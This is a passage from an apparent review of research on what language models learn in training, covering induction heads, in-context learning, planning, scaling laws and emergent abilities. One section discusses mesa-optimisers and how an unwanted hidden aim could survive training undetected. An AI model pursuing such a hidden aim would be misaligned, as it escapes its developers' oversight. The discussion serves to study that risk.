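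As one would expect, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* when the name had already appeared, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or merely appear at the same time, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the previous token's key, a step that normally requires an earlier layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning.

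*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the finished model depends on it. The changed architecture gives better evidence that induction heads made the ability possible. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, and they noted that a model might learn to combine layers in general when induction heads form, which would enable other mechanisms too.

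Later work supports the account in small models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that in a simple transformer with 19 effective parameters, three form the induction head and drive the fall in loss. The head formed at least as quickly without the other 16. But *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that final loss does not consistently rise or fall the later induction heads appear, so forming them sooner does not reliably make a better model.

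### Which data favour in-context learning

A network can also predict well by storing answers in its weights. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested when training favours one strategy over the other. Their transformer saw eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then had to label a ninth. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could copy its label instead.

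They then tested the network on characters it had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random in each sequence. Only in-context learning could beat 50% accuracy. The network learned to do this when its training data contained many bursty sequences and a large number of different characters. Giving each character several possible labels, or showing more varied handwriting, also helped. These changes make memorising harder, while burstiness means that the answer is often earlier in the same sequence.

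Most of the networks that learned well from context remembered few labels. The exception came from training data in which a few characters were very common and most were rare, as words are in ordinary language. At the right degree of imbalance, one network both memorised the common characters and learned new ones from context. Recurrent networks of similar size trained on the same data did not learn from context, so this ability also depends on the architecture.

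In-context learning can also disappear. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment for up to 50 million steps, compared with 500,000 in the earlier one. Every training sequence was bursty, so the network could always get the right label by copying it from context. It first learned to do this, then gradually lost the ability as it memorised the labels, while its training loss kept falling.

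Singh and colleagues suspect that attention never picks out the matching example perfectly, so memorised labels can lower the loss slightly further. They also found signs that the two strategies compete for space in the network. Wider networks kept the ability longer, and a moderate penalty on large weights seemed to preserve it throughout training. Networks also lost the ability later when the training data had an imbalance like that of natural language.

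Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, and the little evidence on these is more reassuring. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) examined copies of GPT-J, an open language model, saved during part of its training. The model's ability to classify news stories from examples in the prompt changed little, although its weights kept changing. Singh and colleagues' result still shows that a network can lose a skill it has learned even while its loss is falling.

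### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

A network cannot rely on copying when the answer appears nowhere in the prompt. For example, a prompt might contain pairs of numbers that follow a rule, then a new number to which the network must apply that rule. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) argues that some transformers solve such problems by performing gradient descent on the examples within a forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces a prediction.

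Suppose the prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new input $x_q$. To fit a linear rule $y = Wx$, one can start from $W = 0$ and reduce the squared error on the examples:

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2$$

One gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $W$ from zero to $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$. The prediction for the new input is then

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q)$$

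A linear attention layer can compute this sum exactly. It weights each earlier token's value by how well that token's key matches the current token's query, then adds the results. If the keys are the $x_i$, the values are the $y_i$ and the query is $x_q$, scaling the total by $\eta/N$ gives $\hat y$. Linear attention omits the usual softmax, which makes the attention weights positive and makes them add up to 1.

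For example, suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and the step size is 0.2. Multiplying the new input by each example input gives attention weights of 3 and 6, so the layer outputs (0.2 / 2) × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3. The right answer is 6, because the pairs follow $y = 2x$, but after one layer the learned rule is only $y = x$. The layer also subtracts this rule's predictions from the example targets, leaving 1 and 2. A second layer adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, for a prediction of 4.5. Each further layer halves the remaining error.

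This shows that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten inputs each. Its predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step with the best step size, including on inputs larger or smaller than those in training. After correcting for scale, they could average the trained weights with the constructed ones without raising the loss. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent, but a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps described them well.

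In another test, each $x_i$ and $y_i$ were separate tokens. A two-layer network, which needed softmax in its first layer, first merged each pair, much as an induction head's first layer records the previous token, and then performed about as well as one gradient step. Networks closer to a standard transformer matched the construction less well.

Theory supports the result for the simplest case. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a single linear attention layer reaches its lowest possible loss by performing one step of gradient descent when the inputs are normally distributed. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more general version in which the layer also rescales the inputs, and each additional layer can perform another step. The architecture partly explains the result, since a single linear attention layer can compute little else that would lower the loss.

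### Do language models do this too?

Shen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that large language models learn from prompts this way. In the regression experiments, every training sequence was a list of examples followed by a question, in the same format as the test, but ordinary text isn't arranged like this. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction would also need key and query matrices with more than 99.99% of their entries equal to zero, and the real matrices are much less sparse.

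The sparsity comparison is weaker than it looks, because only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction. A network that stored $x$ and $y$ along other directions could do the same calculation with matrices that have few zeros.

Their argument about order is more persuasive. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's answers changed when Shen and colleagues rearranged eight examples in the prompt. This rules out an exact match with full-batch gradient descent, but not with methods that process examples one at a time. *Beyond the Black Box* reports that the construction becomes such a method when tokens can attend only to earlier ones, as in a language model. That version is not guaranteed to reach the best answer.

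Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same examples they put in its prompt, and the two procedures changed the model's output probabilities differently. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains a hypothesis. Gradient descent in a forward pass is therefore well established for small networks trained on regression, but not for language models.

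### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token at a time, but it may prepare for a particular word much earlier. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and other candidates were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had guessed that it wrote without much forethought and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

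When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line leading to "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "light", for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", a sensible line that led to the inserted word even though that word broke the rhyme.

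These interventions are good evidence of planning because the target affected the words before it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* requires a planning representation to cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it, as when a model writes "an" because "accountant" will follow. It found that some models meet this standard in simple cases. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

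Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for a similar mechanism in three families of open models, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the rhyming word much better than probes at the first word of the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. This switched the second line to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples from Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in any other model.

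Those other models relied throughout on the last word of the first line. They could look back at it through attention when they had to rhyme, so they did not have to choose a word early. The probes had detected information that these models did not use at the line break. The result for Gemma is also less specific than the one for Claude, because it shows that the model uses the rhyming sound at the line break, not that it has already chosen a word. The Gemma result comes from only five pairs of prompts, with rates from 40% to 90%.

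Other studies find more planning in larger models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that in models with 8 and 14 billion weights, steering the features for rhymes changed the words leading up to the rhyme more than random sampling did. In models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, steering had no more effect than sampling. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes planning circuits in open models that resemble those in Claude.

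Pre-caching could produce such plans, but Claude had also been trained further as an assistant, so the experiments can't show whether it learned to plan from prediction alone.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In chess, researchers know the best line of play, so they can check whether a network represents it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network in Leela Chess Zero without the separate program that normally searches through possible moves. The network proposes a move in one forward pass. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

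One test of whether a chess network looks ahead used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it, and White checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues slightly altered each position and copied the activity at one square from the altered position into the original. Replacing the activity at the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. In log odds, this effect was more than three times the average effect at the most sensitive other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square.

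They also found an attention head that moves information from the third move's destination back to the first's. Setting one of its attention weights to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

The puzzles were unusually complex, and the team did not work out the full algorithm or whether the network compares different lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position.

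Leela's training explains why look-ahead would help. The network learned to predict the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, so it could lower its loss by reproducing some of what those searches found. It is therefore a predictor, but its training data came from a program that chose moves in order to win.

The network's look-ahead does not always determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move each layer favoured and found 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer had the right answer but the final output did not. Look-ahead still worked in these positions, but later layers seemed to override it in favour of safer moves, often rejecting a sacrifice. Steering the network away from this preference led it to solve 71.7% of these puzzles.

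### Is any of this an aim?

An induction head has no aim, because it doesn't switch to other outputs when its usual ones stop working. It copies what followed an earlier token even when doing so makes the prediction worse, as with "Mrs Potter".

The regression networks come closer because their layers reduce a definite quantity, the squared error on the examples in the prompt. Reducing this error is a sub-objective, since it differs from the training loss. But the weights fix the procedure and the number of layers fixes the number of steps, so the network can't switch to another procedure if this one fails.

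Claude's rhyming is even closer to evidence of an aim. When the researchers changed the target word, the model wrote a different line to reach the new word. This is an aim in a limited sense, and it concerns one line of a poem. The experiments don't show any lasting preference about what happens outside the text.

Finding a planning mechanism in a network, as in Leela, is not enough to establish that the network has an aim. Leela also estimates each side's chance of winning. In 97.0% of the puzzles where it abandoned the right answer, it estimated a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose. If the whole network were choosing moves to win, it should have used those estimates and chosen the correct move.

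Discussions of larger concerns about aims often use the term "mesa-optimiser", from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The paper distinguishes a system that has been optimised by training from one that runs an optimisation process itself. An image classifier is usually only the first. If a trained network runs an optimisation process, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the training algorithm is the base optimiser. The two can have different objectives, so a network might do well in training while pursuing something its developers did not intend. The paper calls the problem of making the objectives match "inner alignment".

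By this definition, von Oswald and colleagues count their regression networks as mesa-optimisers. These networks' inner objective is harmless and helps them predict. The concern is that a network could have a broader objective, such as changing the world in some way, and predict text only as a means to it. The regression results show that training can produce an inner optimisation process, but they are little evidence about whether that process would ever have such an objective.

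### Would training remove an unwanted aim?

Many people doubt that prediction training could produce a network with an extra aim of its own, because gradient descent adjusts every weight towards better predictions. If the aim makes predictions worse, training should weaken it. If it adds a calculation but leaves the predictions unchanged, the weights it uses could do something more useful. There are also far more ways to predict text without such an aim than with one.

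The usual reply is that gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, so it may not find the best network. The same weights may support both the aim and the predictions, so that any small change that weakens the aim also makes the predictions worse. An extreme hypothetical case is a network that runs an encrypted program, which almost any small change would break.

An aim that rarely affects the output has little effect on the loss. If it changes the prediction for one token in a billion, and raises the loss on that token by 10 nats, it raises the average loss by only 0.00000001 nats. If it never affects the output during training, the prediction loss provides no pressure to remove it, though a penalty on large weights might still remove it.

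This reply does more to explain how an unwanted aim could survive than how one could form. The loss neither penalizes nor rewards a calculation that never affects the predictions, so such a calculation would have to arise by chance or as a by-product of something useful.

Experiments on features and skills partly support both positions. Zhang and colleagues proved that training can make a network respond to an irrelevant background, so not everything a network learns has to be useful in itself. Hermann and Lampinen found that irrelevant features mostly faded, and Singh and colleagues saw even a useful general skill disappear. None of these experiments involved an aim, so how far the results apply to aims is debatable.

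The most plausible by-product of prediction training is the ability to work out what someone with a given goal would do next, since people write with goals and this ability helps a model predict their text. The model might then need only a small change to use the ability outside the passages where it is predicting such a person. Sceptics answer that prediction training would not reward even that small change. Their objection does not apply to later reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for the results it achieves.

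## Can new skills be forecast from the loss?

Researchers found induction heads, planned rhymes and look-ahead in chess by examining networks that already had them. Before a large training run, developers can forecast the average prediction loss quite accurately, but they can infer little from it about which skills the network will have.

### What a scaling law forecasts

The forecast comes from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and its amount of training data. With letters in place of its constants, the Chinchilla formula that Arora and Goyal use is

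$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where $N$ and $D$ are again the numbers of weights and training tokens. Developers train many small models, fit the constants to their losses, and then calculate the loss of a model they can afford to train only once.

The computation needed for training is proportional to $N \times D$. If developers divide a computing budget $C$ between size and data in the best way, the excess loss above $E$ is proportional to

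$$C^{-ab/(a+b)}$$

With Chinchilla's exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, this power is about −0.15, so ten times as much computation removes about 30% of the excess loss. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that such curves have held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

Even the loss is hard to forecast from very small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of training settings (such as the learning rate) at each size, they could see no law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate. They needed many combinations because the law describes only the best model at each size, and small models are very sensitive to these settings.

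A scaling law forecasts the average loss over all tokens, and very different changes can produce the same average. Suppose one skill would lower the loss by 1 nat on 1% of tokens, and another would do the same on a different 1%. Learning either skill lowers the average by 0.01 nats, so developers can't tell from a forecast of that drop which skill to expect.

The average loss can also hide large changes that cancel. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained language models with 14 to 472 million weights and tracked the loss on individual tokens. Early in training, the average loss began to fall much more slowly, mainly because improvements on some tokens were increasingly cancelled by deterioration on others. The share that cancelled rose from about 50% to 95%. At 95%, every 21 units of improvement are offset by 19 units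 of deterioration, leaving a net improvement of 2 units.

Skills can change abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) followed Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion weights through training. The models' accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved steadily, but their accuracy on trivia questions with no answer options rose suddenly, late in training.

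### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and they collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems, but accuracy jumped at 13 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

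A smaller model's failure can mislead people about what a larger one will be able to do. In one of their examples, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even with 175 billion weights. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. PaLM, which has the same basic design but 540 billion weights, later did better than chance.

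Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Probability that all ten are correct |
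|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 6.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

Per-token accuracy rises by the same amount in each row, but exact-match accuracy stays near zero and then jumps from about 0.11 to 0.60. On a small test, a model with a true score of 0.001 will usually score exactly zero. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors aren't independent, but the formula roughly reproduced the published curves.

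Schaeffer and colleagues also had good evidence from real models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model's most probable option was correct. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth curves. With more test questions, even the smallest models they tested did better than chance.

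Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six BIG-Bench tasks with sudden jumps in score, they found that the loss on the correct answer was falling while the scores stayed near chance. They argued that this could not explain everything, and later evidence supports them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found tasks on which performance began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous measures.

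Part of the remaining abruptness comes from chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of random seeds to train small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The groups remained distinct under a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

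As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who trains only one network at each size will see a jump if one happens to fail and the next larger one succeeds. There was also a real threshold, since almost no network succeeded until it had at least three layers, or two attention heads per layer.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights, then trained 80 copies on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When 10% of the data were MMLU questions, one group of copies scored near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The groups differed mainly in whether the copies had learned to answer in the required format, so the difference in scores reveals little about how well they knew the subjects.

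The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that scoring rules explain some but not all of the reported jumps. This largely settles the original dispute, though it is often still unclear whether a jump in behaviour reflects a change in the network's internal mechanism.

If accuracy per token rises predictably, developers can calculate roughly when exact-match accuracy will rise sharply. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 0.3 to 0.4, but also raises that of one wrong option from 0.2 to 0.5. The loss on the right answer improves, but the model now gets the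 question wrong.

### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a way for sudden gains in individual skills to add up to a smooth loss curve. They assume that prediction depends on many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. They also assume that usefulness follows a power law, so that the $k$-th quantum helps with a share of predictions equal to

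$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it helps, the excess loss after a network has learned the first $n$ is proportional to the sum of the remaining $p_k$. This sum is approximately proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, which is a power law like those in scaling laws.

If $\alpha = 1$, the first quantum helps with about 61% of predictions, the tenth with 0.6% and the hundredth with 0.006%. About 6% of the original excess remains after a network has learned ten quanta, and about 0.6% after it has learned a hundred. Learning the hundredth removes less than a ten-thousandth of the original excess, so nobody could see it in the loss curve, even though the model may have gained a whole new skill. The curve would also look the same if any two equally frequent skills changed places.

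To connect this with scaling laws, Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of weights. A network with $N$ weights then learns a number of quanta proportional to $N$, and its excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. They also assume that the network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum. Rarer quanta require a larger dataset to supply that many examples, so the excess loss falls more slowly with dataset size $D$, as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

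"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes an experiment on an artificial task built to fit its assumptions, with 500 parity problems whose frequencies follow a power law. Networks learned each problem abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that many abrupt gains can add up to a smooth loss curve, but not that language has the same structure as the task.

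The evidence from language models is weaker. In six Pythia models of increasing size, the loss fell as a power of the number of weights, with an exponent of 0.083. If the theory is right, the frequencies of the quanta should then fall with an exponent of about −1.08. Michaud and colleagues tried to measure this exponent by grouping 10,000 tokens by how similarly they would change the smallest model's weights. The group sizes gave an exponent of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

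Most tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that many quanta contribute to each of these predictions, but admit that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation. They call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest".

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes an extension in which networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. The original model also treats quanta as independent, but networks that learn staircase functions clearly use one skill to learn the next.

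Under the quanta model, one might forecast a skill by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. Someone would first have to name the skill and then recognise where it would help.

### Do models learn skills in the same order?

If different models learn skills in the same order, developers could use one model's history to anticipate another's. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested this with 91 tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as putting a word into capitals or translating it from French, and 38 combined several steps, such as translating a word and then capitalising the result. The team took open models with 410 million to 13 billion weights, tested copies saved during training, and recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task.

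The models learned the skills in a similar order. Copying and simple pronoun questions came early, followed by changing letter case, then word endings, as in "running", then translation. The rank correlation between two models' orders, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. These figures cover all 45 pairs of ten models. The paper describes its sample as nine models, but its correlations include a tenth, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights.

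The agreement depends heavily on using a fixed threshold. In a check on 36 pairs, the average correlation was 0.86 with a threshold of 50% accuracy, but it fell to 0.53 when the threshold was half of each model's own best score on a task. Liu and colleagues argue that a relative threshold is misleading, because a weak model can reach half of a very low best score without being able to do the task. This is reasonable, but a fixed threshold can mislead too. The team placed all the tasks that a model never learned together at the end of its order, so two models that fail at the same hard tasks will seem to learn skills in a more similar order.

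Combined skills usually came after their parts. In 54 of the 76 cases Liu and colleagues report, the combined task appeared no earlier than either of its components. In 19 it came before one of them, and in three, all of which involved finding a first letter, it came before both. So the order is a useful guide, but developers can't assume that a model lacks a combined skill because it fails at one of the parts.

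Liu and colleagues then predicted how accuracy on a combined task changed over training without using that task's scores. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity just before it gave a correct answer. They predicted the combined task's learning curve from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar activity. For 26 combined tasks, the average $R^2$ was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model.

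This method predicts a missing curve rather than a future skill, because it needs activity from correct answers, which means the model must already be able to do the task at least sometimes, and it uses the other tasks' scores from the whole of training. The reported $R^2$ is a squared correlation, which measures whether the curves have the same shape and can be high even if the predicted accuracy is consistently too high or too low. The average error in accuracy was between 7 and 20 percentage points. It rose to between 19 and 32 points when the team used only simple tasks to make the predictions, so much of the information about a combined task came from other combinations.

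### Forecasting by fine-tuning a smaller model

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast skills that no available model yet shows. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes it start to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so earlier in its development. More examples raise that loss further. They measured this effect with different numbers of examples and could then estimate the loss at which a model given only a few examples in its prompt would start to beat chance.

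They describe accuracy as flat until the pretraining loss $L$ falls below a starting point $S$, and then as a rising straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = A\,\max(S - L,\,0) + B$$

Here $B$ is the score for guessing and $A$ is the slope of the line. After fine-tuning on $D$ examples, the starting point is

$$S(D) = k\,(\log D)^{c} + S_0$$

The team fits the constants $k$, $c$ and $S_0$ to the results of many fine-tuning runs, then sets $D$ to the number of examples in the prompt.

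They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. Copies of the 3-billion-weight model saved during training had almost no success on the tasks without fine-tuning. Using only these copies, they predicted the loss at which the 7- and 13-billion-weight models would start to succeed. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the actual one.

They then removed the most advanced copies to see how early they could have made the forecast. For the earliest forecast that worked, the table shows how much more computation the first successful model needed than the most advanced model used in the forecast.

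| Benchmark | Computation ahead |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

This improves on extrapolating a flat line, but it forecasts only a short way ahead. Snell and colleagues point out that for skills that smaller models already show, OpenAI has made forecasts 1,000 times ahead in compute. Snell and colleagues also chose the formula for $S(D)$ by comparing alternatives on these same four benchmarks, so it may be less accurate on new tasks.

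Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights solved almost none of the programming problems in APPS, a difficult benchmark. The method predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion weights, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. No Llama 2 model that large existed, so the forecast could not be tested.

Nobody knows exactly why fine-tuning shifts the starting point. It might speed up a change that further pretraining would bring about anyway, or it might bring out an ability the model already has. The method can forecast a skill only if there is a set of examples of that skill. Snell and colleagues warn that it may also work less well for skills that combine many others, such as acting as an agent.

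### How often forecasts from loss fail

Many researchers have tried extrapolating task scores directly from the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relationship in only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, fell as the loss improved, went up and down, or showed no clear trend.

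Lourie and colleagues classified the shapes of curves they could already see in full. They did not measure the errors of forecasts made in advance, so the 61% is not the share of forecasts that fail. Some of the irregular tasks might look predictable with larger tests or a wider range of models. In one study, scores on the reading test BoolQ had no trend because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared in another study with a wider range.

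More seriously, a trend can change with the details of the experiment. CommonsenseQA had a smooth curve in one study and an irregular one in another, which used fewer answer options and differed in other ways. On a set of conversational questions, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text also changed which of two training datasets looked better.

Loss is a better guide to a model's skills when the models being compared were trained on the same data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a 2025 result that such models have the same capabilities at the same loss, even if their sizes and architectures differ. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models with nearly identical loss performed quite differently, so the rule has exceptions. Even where it holds, developers can use it to predict a new model's skills only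 at a loss where someone has already tested a model.

Forecasters can do better by using more than the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a separate neural network to predict a model's future task scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, this network did 44% better on average than a standard curve that uses only the average loss. This supports the idea that averaging discards useful information, but the method still needs past scores on the task it forecasts.

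### Skills nobody has thought to test

Every successful forecast in this section starts with a named skill. Liu and colleagues wrote 91 tasks, and Snell and colleagues needed training examples for each benchmark. A developer worried about a particular skill can use such methods to get some warning, but they don't work for a skill that nobody has listed, because there are no test scores to extrapolate. In 2022, Wei and colleagues wrote that researchers probably didn't know the full range of tasks that language models could already do from a few examples.

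Arora and Goyal's theory gives a reason to expect that a model will gain unplanned skills as its loss falls, but it can't predict which of those skills will be useful or dangerous.

The grouping method that Michaud and colleagues used to measure frequencies can find skills that nobody has listed in advance. In most of its 400 groups, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for a consistent reason, but in one group it had to continue a numerical sequence. However, the team applied the method only to tokens that the model already predicted confidently and correctly, so it can show what a model has learned but not what a larger one will learn.

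Developers have the training text before they train the model, and could search it for skills that would help to predict it. But even a perfect ranking of skills by how much they improve prediction would give developers no reason to expect some of what networks acquire, such as the background features that Zhang and colleagues studied or a preference for owls picked up from lists of numbers.

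## What do loss and behaviour tests reveal about a finished model?

Once training ends, developers can measure a model's loss and test its skills directly instead of forecasting them. Both methods can miss a great deal, because models with the same loss can differ in what they can do, and a model that fails a test may still have the skill.

### Equal loss, different skills

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared models of equal loss in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated sentences from an artificial grammar, which let them calculate the lowest loss any predictor could reach. They trained transformers to fill in a hidden word, then used linear probes to read off parts of each sentence's grammatical structure.

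| Model | Prediction loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training that also tried to harm later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

Both transformers had 235 million weights. The look-up table is an imaginary model whose internal activity consists only of the correct probabilities for the hidden word. It has the lowest possible loss but the worst scores, so the ordinary network's advantage must come from something not needed to reach a low loss. The scores measure how easily a linear probe can read the grammar, so a low score doesn't mean the information is missing.

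Large language models never get this close to the lowest possible loss, but they show a similar effect. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 3 billion weights and changed only the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Their optimiser takes short steps on text from several sources in turn and treats the total movement as the gradient. This favours weights at which text from the different sources produces similar gradients. The largest model ended with nearly the same pretraining loss as one trained normally, but its accuracy was 15% higher on school mathematics, 8% higher on harder mathematics and 4% higher on programming.

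### How the optimiser chooses between equal solutions

Even at the lowest possible loss, training does not stand still. The average gradient is zero, but the gradient from any one batch is not, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The weights therefore keep jittering. If many settings of the weights share the lowest loss, the jitter slowly moves the network among them. It raises the loss more where the loss curves sharply, so the network drifts towards flatter regions. Liu and colleagues prove that the drift follows

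$$\frac{d\theta}{d\tau} = -\tfrac14\,\nabla_\Gamma\,\mathrm{Tr}\left[\nabla^2 L(\theta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, the trace adds up the curvature of the loss $L$, and $\nabla_\Gamma$ is the slope along the set of equally good solutions. One unit of $\tau$ takes $1/\eta^2$ training steps, or a million steps for a step size $\eta$ of 0.001.

An example with strings of brackets shows why flatness might matter. Each string has equally many left and right brackets, and the network has to fill in a hidden one. Two neurons can do this by counting the brackets to find which kind is missing. Many random neurons, with suitable output weights, can also always give the right answer. Only the counting neurons directly measure how unbalanced a string is, which is what the later task requires.

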